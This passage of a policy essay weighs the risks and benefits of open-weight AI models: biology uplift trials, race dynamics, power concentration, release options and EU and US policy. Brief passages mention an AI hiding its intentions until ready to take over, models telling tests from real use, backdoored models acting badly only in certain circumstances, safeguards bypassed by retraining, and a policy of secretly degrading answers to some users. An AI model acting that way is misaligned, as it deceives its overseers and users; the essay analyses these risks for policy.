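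About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have slightly reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

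The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is also a reason not to treat the biology scores in OpenAI's gpt-oss study as forecasts of what people would achieve in a laboratory. It cannot show how much the models would help a trained biologist, or what a group could do with a year of practice.

The trial also can't show what newer models would add. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. All three models came out after the trial. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which concerned knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. SaferAI's results are also test scores, so they don't show whether a beginner with GLM-5.2 would have done better than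 the trial's participants in 2025.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to beginners trying to make biological weapons. A closed developer can relax its safeguards if the fear turns out to be exaggerated, but a developer that publishes the weights and later finds the fear justified cannot add safeguards to the copies people already have.

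### Waiting for a first limited harm

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may let people suffer serious harm. Scott Alexander argues for waiting on open weights, though he doubts that open release can last. He calls himself neutral, and thinks opponents of open release should state their predictions honestly and save their political influence for other causes.

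Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people resist even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demand drastic action once the first part of it happens. He therefore thinks campaigning for early action is worthwhile only if the first warning would come too late. He thinks this would happen in a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was ready. With criminal hacking, he expects the warning to come early enough, because a few billion dollars of damage would lead governments to ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

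Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects it to follow a similar course. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign might then kill two people instead of one, and he thinks governments would panic and ban everything. He also thinks open weights could protect people from depending on a few corporations, so supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

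Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, governments would have three years to receive a warning. With one noticeable attempt every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in that time would be about 22%. With one every five years, it would be about 55%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on frequent failures. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and thinks hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments.

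Even a timely warning would not let anyone recall the models. A ban after the first attack could stop new releases, but people would still have the model that the attacker used and any better ones released since. Alexander's argument therefore works only if the first harm is small and nobody could do much worse with the models already in circulation.

Something similar happened in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, including one called EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. WannaCry was the kind of warning Alexander has in mind. Six weeks later the NotPetya attack, which spread partly through the same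 tool, caused about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate.

Alexander could fairly answer that the internet survived and that he had allowed for billions of dollars in losses. His case for waiting is fairly strong for hacking. It is weaker for biology, because his example of gradual progress uses weapons like anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. With a contagious disease, an attacker either fails to produce it or starts an outbreak that grows without further help. The first successful attack could therefore be very large even if AI were still at the twofold stage and had only doubled the chance of success.

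## Does openness intensify the race or spread power?

Nick Bostrom worried in 2017 that developers would neglect safety if openness kept their competitors close behind them. This concerned him more than criminals with a downloaded model. But he also thought openness could prevent a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

### Bostrom's argument

By openness Bostrom mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. His argument about the race has four steps:

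1. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.
2. Some safety work may be possible only when an advanced system is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines that it takes six months.
3. A leader less than six months ahead would lose its lead by stopping to do this work.
4. If there are many close competitors, at least one will probably carry on without safeguards, and a large group will find it harder to agree to wait.

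A similar problem arises if safety makes a system less effective. Only a leader with a long lead could run a safe system a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and still stay ahead, at least for a while.

The second step is the most doubtful. If developers can do most of the safety work in advance, a short lead matters much less. Openness could also improve that work. Developers get less objective feedback about safety than about capability, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and Bostrom thought outsiders might correct this bias.

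A close race also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom thought this attractive, but he worried about many independent powers. If some future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, the world may need strong global coordination to survive, which is probably easier with fewer parties. He judged that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, increase the risk of catastrophe.

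He therefore favoured some kinds of openness over others. He thought developers should share safety techniques, and he generally welcomed openness about their goals and governance. Competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but it may also intensify the race. Publishing code and science does less harm if advanced AI is far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and close later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a firm promise to share.

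People may also disagree about openness because they weigh future generations differently. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so faster progress could matter enormously to people alive today if advanced AI would greatly extend their lives. They may also prefer a guaranteed share of its benefits to a chance at a very large one, which makes a close race more attractive. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about avoiding a catastrophe that prevented them from existing, even if that delayed the benefits.

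### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about safety into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

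A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning the race. If one lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to almost 60%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 54%. The other team has the same incentive. If both lower their safety level to 0.9, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but only a 45% chance of winning without a disaster.

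Each team gains by cutting safety further until both reach a level of 0.5. At that point, a team that went down to 0.4 would win more often, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25% to about 24%. With both teams at 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time. Both would have been better off if they could have committed to complete safety.

If *n* teams know nothing about capabilities, they choose a safety level of *µ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower. Five teams in the same situation would choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster would be 80%. The table applies the paper's formulas to this and other cases, with *µ* equal to 1 throughout.

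| Risk of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. When enmity between teams is low, however, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

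More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Openness does not appear in the model, but it could affect most of the variables. It probably adds teams, makes their capabilities more similar (a lower *µ*) and lets them learn more about one another, all of which usually increase the risk. It could also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to do this. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk stays at 50% with five teams instead of two if enmity falls from 1 to 0.4. Nobody has measured whether sharing research reduces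 enmity by nearly that much.

The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that precautions always slow a team down. If several developers could release similar systems and all stay in business, they would gain less from finishing first and from skipping precautions. The percentages help show which changes make a race more dangerous, but they are not forecasts.

### When the race needs vast computing power

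Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once developers shared their algorithms, and the cost of training a leading model suggests he was right.

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since January, open models had been four months behind on average, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was three months.

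The gap may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared in July, after Epoch's estimate. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert wrote that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. So Kimi K3 may be very good without being a sign that Chinese developers are catching up faster.

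These estimates describe the companies that train the best open models. People who download the models are in a much weaker position, because they have the finished weights but usually lack the training data, experienced staff and computing power to produce a successor. A model that was four months behind at release will be sixteen months behind a year later unless somebody improves it.

Even a company that trains a strong open model may be better at following than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in Epoch AI's data, slightly more than the 147.4 of Grok 4, a closed model about six months older. Epoch's estimates imply that training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5, and that GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.0, took about 11 times as much. Epoch calls its figures for both closed models speculative, but the differences are large enough that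 Kimi K2.5 would still have used less computing power even if those figures were considerably off.

Interconnects attributes part of the difference to catching up being cheaper than inventing the next approach. A follower can see what worked and skip the experiments that failed. It can also train on the leader's outputs. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had done this on an industrial scale with Anthropic's Fable model. Lambert thinks such distillation contributed little to Kimi K3. He also thinks Chinese developers' efficiency could eventually put them in the lead, though he does not consider this the most likely outcome.

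Shared research also helps them. Lambert traces part of Kimi K3's design to Gated Delta Networks, a method published in late 2024 that Qwen's latest models also use in a related form. Bostrom had this kind of openness in mind, and it can narrow the gap between competitors even if nobody releases any weights.

A four-month lead would be too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work. But a leading company's closest competitors are usually other closed developers. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released a week earlier, scored 156.2, a difference within the margin of error. If OpenAI had paused alone, Anthropic would probably have overtaken it long before any open model did. If the leading companies agree to pause together, open models matter more, because they limit how long the pause could last before others caught up.

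### Does openness spread power?

The version of the July 2026 letter in support of open weights on Microsoft's website argues that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned about who makes decisions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks efforts to prevent this are letting a handful of companies decide who can work on the best models and what research they can do.

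Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. He objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. People with their own copy of a model are safe from such interference.

But he does not think publishing weights is enough. He wants universities, companies and governments to pool money, staff and computing power in a research commons, so that scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' spending, but he hopes a smaller budget would push it towards ideas those companies overlook.

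Elizabeth Seger defends access with more reservations. *Democratising AI* (2023), which she co-wrote, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Open weights clearly help with use, and also with development, at least for people who adapt existing models. They do much less to share profits, and they don't necessarily give users a say in governance. Moonshot's users, for example, have no vote on what it releases next.

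David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West are the main critics of the claim that openness spreads power. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they argue that people use "open" so loosely that it often describes an aspiration or a marketing claim. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they write that AI requires expensive resources that are "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the later version in Nature, says that claims about openness often distract from this concentration.

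They are largely right about the resources. PyTorch is open, but most people run it on Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's closed routines, and Nvidia is now trying to buy the main site for sharing models. Large cloud companies can also earn money by hosting models that others paid to train. An open release can therefore weaken one powerful company and strengthen another.

But control of resources is only one kind of power. A hospital that runs an open model on rented machines still depends on a cloud company, but it can switch to another and keep the same model. With a closed model, it may have to accept whatever changes the developer makes. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) also points to the small groups that compress and repackage models, which now influence what ordinary developers can use. Openness gives people more freedom to choose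 and adapt models, but still only a few companies can create the best ones.

### Would strong open models slow the frontier?

On 17 July 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. Ball, a former White House adviser, is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models. He argued that open-weight models discourage companies from investing in computing infrastructure. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that he later narrowed the claim, saying that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do but slow the development of better models.

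His reasoning depends on timing. In an earlier essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that companies recover the cost of a leading model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. As an invented example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $300 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. With a four-month lead it earns $1.2 billion, which covers the training cost, but with a three-month lead it earns $900 million and the company loses money. A slightly shorter lead could therefore make a big difference to investment.

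Stout replies that cheap, interchangeable products do not necessarily end investment. Linux copied many functions of Windows, and companies then made money from the phones and cloud services they built on Linux. He also thinks Ball contradicts himself, because customers will keep paying for the best models if those are much more valuable than free ones, and will switch only if the extra quality is not worth the price.

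Stout's first point is stronger than his second. A new model could be very valuable to society and still lose money if others copied its abilities within weeks, which is the usual argument for patents.

Companies that host open models still pay for computing, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out, so a closed developer with more efficient models could compete on the cost of finishing a task. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold. If so, the shortage of capacity should support prices for a while even when the weights are free.

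Spending figures do not yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 and reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to Epoch's projection of $155.1 billion. This is evidence that earlier open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, did not scare investors away, but it is less reassuring about later ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Cloud companies can also profit from hosting open models, so their spending could keep rising while closed developers struggle.

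Lambert accepts Ball's mechanism but welcomes the result. He expects lower margins to leave the leading laboratories with less to reinvest and to make investors more cautious. He argues in Interconnects that this would give society more time to deal with new capabilities and concentrate less power in a few companies. But he doubts the effect is large enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies.

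If Lambert is right, openness could delay the most dangerous systems while also narrowing the gap between the leader and its rivals. Researchers would have more time for safety work that can be done years in advance, but the leader would have less time for the last-minute safety work in Bostrom's argument.

### What Chinese leadership in open weights is worth

The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Qwen has more derivatives on Hugging Face than any other family. Kaffee and Longpre think such a lead gives a country influence over which languages work well, which cultural assumptions go into everyday tools, and whose companies set technical defaults. Kaffee leads European policy work at Hugging Face, which has an interest in people taking open models seriously. But the argument is plausible, because a developer in another country who builds on Qwen starts with Alibaba's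 choices about data, languages and acceptable answers.

Open release also helps a company that is short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware. American export controls have made open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories by limiting their access to advanced chips. Stout thinks the larger risk for the United States is that firms around the world will come to rely on Chinese chips as well as Chinese models.

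Adoption does not give China control over the copies that people run themselves, since Moonshot cannot withdraw them or raise their price. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users might not know whether a model sends their data home. Weights alone cannot do this, but software used with them could, and an AI agent with internet access might follow instructions hidden in its training. Careful users can block outside connections, but a model that behaves badly only in certain circumstances would be much harder to detect.

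American closed models give their owners more direct power, because a company can withdraw them and a government can order the company to do so. This may be a reason for other countries to avoid them. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert asks why anyone would let a single American company or government control their access to such an important technology. Neither the US nor China can take back a downloaded Chinese model, so it offers some protection against both.

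It is also unclear how China would turn adoption into money. Lambert suggests that its officials expect profits later, after AI companies have built their distribution, as happened with electric cars and solar panels. Stout doubts that a company giving away its weights could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. Stout's argument is stronger for existing models, since customers can keep using the free copies. Chinese companies could still stop publishing their best new models and hope that users are too attached to leave, but Llama's users moved quickly to Qwen once better models appeared.

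A country can lead in open models without leading in AI as a whole. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. The United States also produced 59 significant models in 2025, compared with China's 35. Hedlin wants American developers to release their own frontier open models, partly because this would make it easier for the two governments to agree on safety standards. He argues that China could currently suspect the United States of proposing restrictions on open models to hold back Chinese industry. His plan would reduce that suspicion, but it would also put more developers close to the frontier, and Bostrom argues that this leaves each of them less time for safety.

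## What choices lie between full release and full closure?

Hedlin wants American developers to publish frontier models that are also safer than those available now. Instead of releasing everything to everyone on the first day, a developer can choose who gets a model and when, make its release depend on test results, or train it without the most dangerous material. Each choice reduces some risk, but most also reduce the network benefit.

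### Releasing a model in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. During those nine months it looked for misuse, worked with outside researchers, and found no strong evidence of harm.

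OpenAI could not fully control the timing. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Few people could afford to copy a leading model today, but a competitor might still release a similar one before the last stage.

Staged release, in which smaller versions of a model come out before the full one, keeps nearly all of the network benefit, because everyone eventually gets the weights and tools written for the small versions usually work with the large one. It also gives people time to notice problems and prepare for them. It fails if the danger appears only in the full model or only after the last stage is over.

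Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages by giving more people access to the same model, rather than by releasing larger versions. According to Tse and colleagues, its security partners tested the model privately first, then Z.AI offered access through its own servers, and finally it published the weights. Z.AI could watch for misuse until that last step, but its two-week delay gave defenders very little time to repair the flaws such a model can find.

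### Access for vetted researchers

A developer can also give the weights only to people it has approved. Meta did this with the first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies.

The leak of LLaMA's weights showed that vetting users prevents much of the network benefit of releasing a model. In March 2023, a programmer wrote llama.cpp to run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and hobbyists started r/LocalLLaMA. Far fewer people could have exchanged tools and derivative models if only approved researchers had had the weights.

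Safety research suffers much less, since it does not need millions of users. Researchers may not need their own copy of the model either. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that lets researchers examine and alter what happens inside large open-weight models without running the hardware themselves. A closed developer could offer something similar for its own models while keeping the weights on its own machines.

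Vetting who receives the weights reduces anonymous misuse, but it relies on every approved person keeping them secure. It also lets the developer choose who examines its model. A researcher who has published results that embarrassed the developer may find it harder to get approval, or may soften the next paper to avoid losing access.

### Opening a model after the frontier has moved on

In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. The company was already selling Grok 4, so it gave up little income. The release probably added little risk, since criminals could already download better models. If Dean Ball is right that a leading model earns back its cost in the first few months, many companies could afford to release the weights of their older models too.

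Opening a closed model a year after its release would bring only a small network benefit. Epoch AI put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so the newly opened model would be about eight months behind the open models people could already get. Since people mostly choose the best open model, few would make derivatives of it.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks argues against holding open models back over speculative risks. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on digital services they cannot properly inspect, adapt or control. The term seems too strong for a delay of a few months, after which people can do all three. It applies better to a company that promises to open its models later and then changes its mind.

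Delaying a model's release reduces the risk from hacking more than the risk from biology, because defenders can repair software within months but dangerous biological knowledge stays useful for longer.

### Making release conditional on tests

A developer can also set a limit on how dangerous a model may be and publish the weights only if tests show that the model falls below it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Only models that pass get the network benefit, but they get all of it. Firms may still hesitate to build on a model that passed, because they cannot be sure that its successor will.

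The approach depends on the quality of the tests. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, which give a model questions and check its answers, reveal only the minimum it can do. Leading models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever they change the training data, the training methods, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. Outside testers would also help, since a company that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result.

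### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The other options control who can use a model's dangerous knowledge, or when. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

The team filtered the data in two steps. It used a list of several thousand biological terms to find documents that might be dangerous, then used a small language model to select which of these to remove. It trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, excluding questions that a model could answer from clues in the wording.

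The filtered models did little better than guessing on these questions, and later training on the removed material did not easily restore the missing knowledge. By contrast, Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

Because filtered models can still use dangerous information in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's activations when it begins a harmful answer. Combining it with filtering worked better than filtering alone, but an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the dangerous text could get past all the defences they tested. The attacker would still have to find the text, and how hard that is depends on whether it is rare or available through any search engine.

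Filtering the training data keeps almost all of the network benefit, because anyone can download the model, adapt it and share the result. It mainly hurts people such as vaccine researchers, who may find that the model knows too little about their subject. A developer also has to filter before training, so the method cannot help with models that already exist.

Filtering seems harder to apply to hacking. Much of the code that teaches a model to repair software also teaches it to break software, and few people would adopt a coding model trained without it. Tse and colleagues mention newer research that stores selected abilities in separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the public version. So far researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

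### The framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues, from Z.AI and Concordia AI, combine these options in a set of voluntary recommendations, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers open-weight general-purpose models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the frontier, which would include Z.AI's own models but excludes most open models. It addresses misuse and accidents but not the danger of people losing control of AI, because the team found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse.

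Before training, developers should filter the data and estimate how much more dangerous the finished model would be without its safeguards. Before release, they should:

- simulate attacks in which people retrain or edit the model
- give auditors full access to the weights
- compare the model with existing tools and with closed models.

The framework asks for the most thorough checks on models that surpass the closed frontier, and much lighter ones on models well behind it.

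The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green model's weights in full, but only if the risk from altered versions is also broadly acceptable. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, in which the developer might give access to vetted researchers or host the model on its own servers. A red model stays unpublished until the developer has assessed it again.

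The framework suggests that, after release, the developer monitor public derivatives, look for patterns of abuse in similar hosted models and share warnings with others. Under the framework, sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope would do much of the checking. Watermarks, hidden signals in a model's weights or output, can help trace misuse, but people can remove them. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only ask others to help limit the damage.

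Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but they do not say how much lower. They leave the limit to an overall judgement about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. They also say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm.

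The paper presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice but does not give the test results that justified publishing the weights at the end. Anthropic later bypassed the model's safeguards in most of its simulated tests. The framework leaves enough room for judgment that a stricter developer could have applied it and kept GLM-5.3 in the yellow zone.

### The European Union's partial exemption

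The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Article 53 sets out their basic duties, some of which don't apply to open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
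|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Act does not require developers to publish the training data or code, so some models qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users, which rules out Meta's usual Llama licence.

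Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that a developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. It is debatable whether this applies to a company such as Alibaba, which gives away Qwen's weights and sells hosting for the same model.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. Efficient open models may well fall below it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. At the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, yet the model scored as well as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. The Commission would have to act on its own initiative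 to impose the extra duties on such a model.

Qiu and colleagues analyse how a developer might respond when a regulator exempts models above a certain level of openness. Developers can decline the exemption, so it is much gentler than the full-openness mandate that Xu and colleagues found could raise or lower welfare. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the developer may publish just enough to qualify. As in Habibi's theory, a developer with a better model is generally more likely to stay closed. The exemption is therefore most likely to influence developers of weaker models, whose release matters least for safety.

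### Policy in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight AI but left each developer to decide whether to release a model. It argued that open models were strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. This is close to a network-effects argument in which the benefit goes to a country rather than a company. The plan also proposed improving access to computing power for start-ups and academics and helping small businesses adopt open models.

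At least one later policy gave open models lower priority. In August 2026, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

By then Kimi K3 had made officials more worried about Chinese models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, lists measures that they considered:

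- sanctions
- a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

After objections from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, the US administration focused on making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the administration had not added any of these Chinese developers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they copied American models through distillation. Z.AI had already been on the list since January 2025 because of alleged links to China's military.

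In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme that lets the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. It also excludes American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the programme applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though an open model might be reviewed after a breakthrough. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes the exclusion as lasting "at least for now". All three accounts rely on unnamed people because the White House did not publish the rules.

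The exemption for Chinese models probably changes little, because Chinese companies had no obvious reason to give the American government their models early, and CAISI can download any open-weight model once it is public. The exemption for American models matters more, because it excludes the models for which early testing is most useful. Testing before release could lead a developer to keep dangerous weights private, but after release the government can only warn people about them.

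Congress has considered a milder measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) records that it reached the House on 27 August. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), announced on 1 September that a subcommittee had approved it. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also assess models from adversary countries for risks such as censorship, poor safeguards and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American ones. As Evans describes it, the bill would not ban Chinese models or require anyone to release weights.

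The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of eleven other AI bills approved by committees in July had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Evans, a Republican, would need their support to revive his bill.

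### Paying for a steady supply of open models

None of these rules gives a developer a reason to keep publishing good models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes offering companies protection from antitrust law in exchange for open releases. Leading American companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation of their models. Those that accepted it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

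A release schedule could help create a network effect, because people are more willing to learn a tool and build on it if they expect good successors. The Manhattan Institute argues that American open releases are currently one-off events that developers cannot plan around. Chinese companies also tend to use more generous licences. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases have one of two common permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases.

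The proposal also has a security motive. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges no public evidence that the Chinese state had planted a backdoor. It also notes that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in a government test, so publishing the weights does not in itself make a model insecure.

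The main objection is that few models may be suitable, as the Manhattan Institute concedes. A model must be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and its developer must gain at least as much from the antitrust protection as it loses by releasing the model. Even fewer models would qualify if Chinese models caught up, because American companies would then have to give away newer models that they were still selling. The deal is also voluntary, so a company could refuse it. A shared defence against distillation would need close supervision, since the companies involved would benefit from weakening their cheapest competitors.

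Tan and colleagues propose public funding for openness instead. They argue that downloadable weights are of little use to people who cannot afford to run them, so governments should pay for hosting, further training and support as well as the first training run. Public institutions would run these services and answer to the public for them. They could also pool data about how people use open models, which is now scattered across many separate machines.

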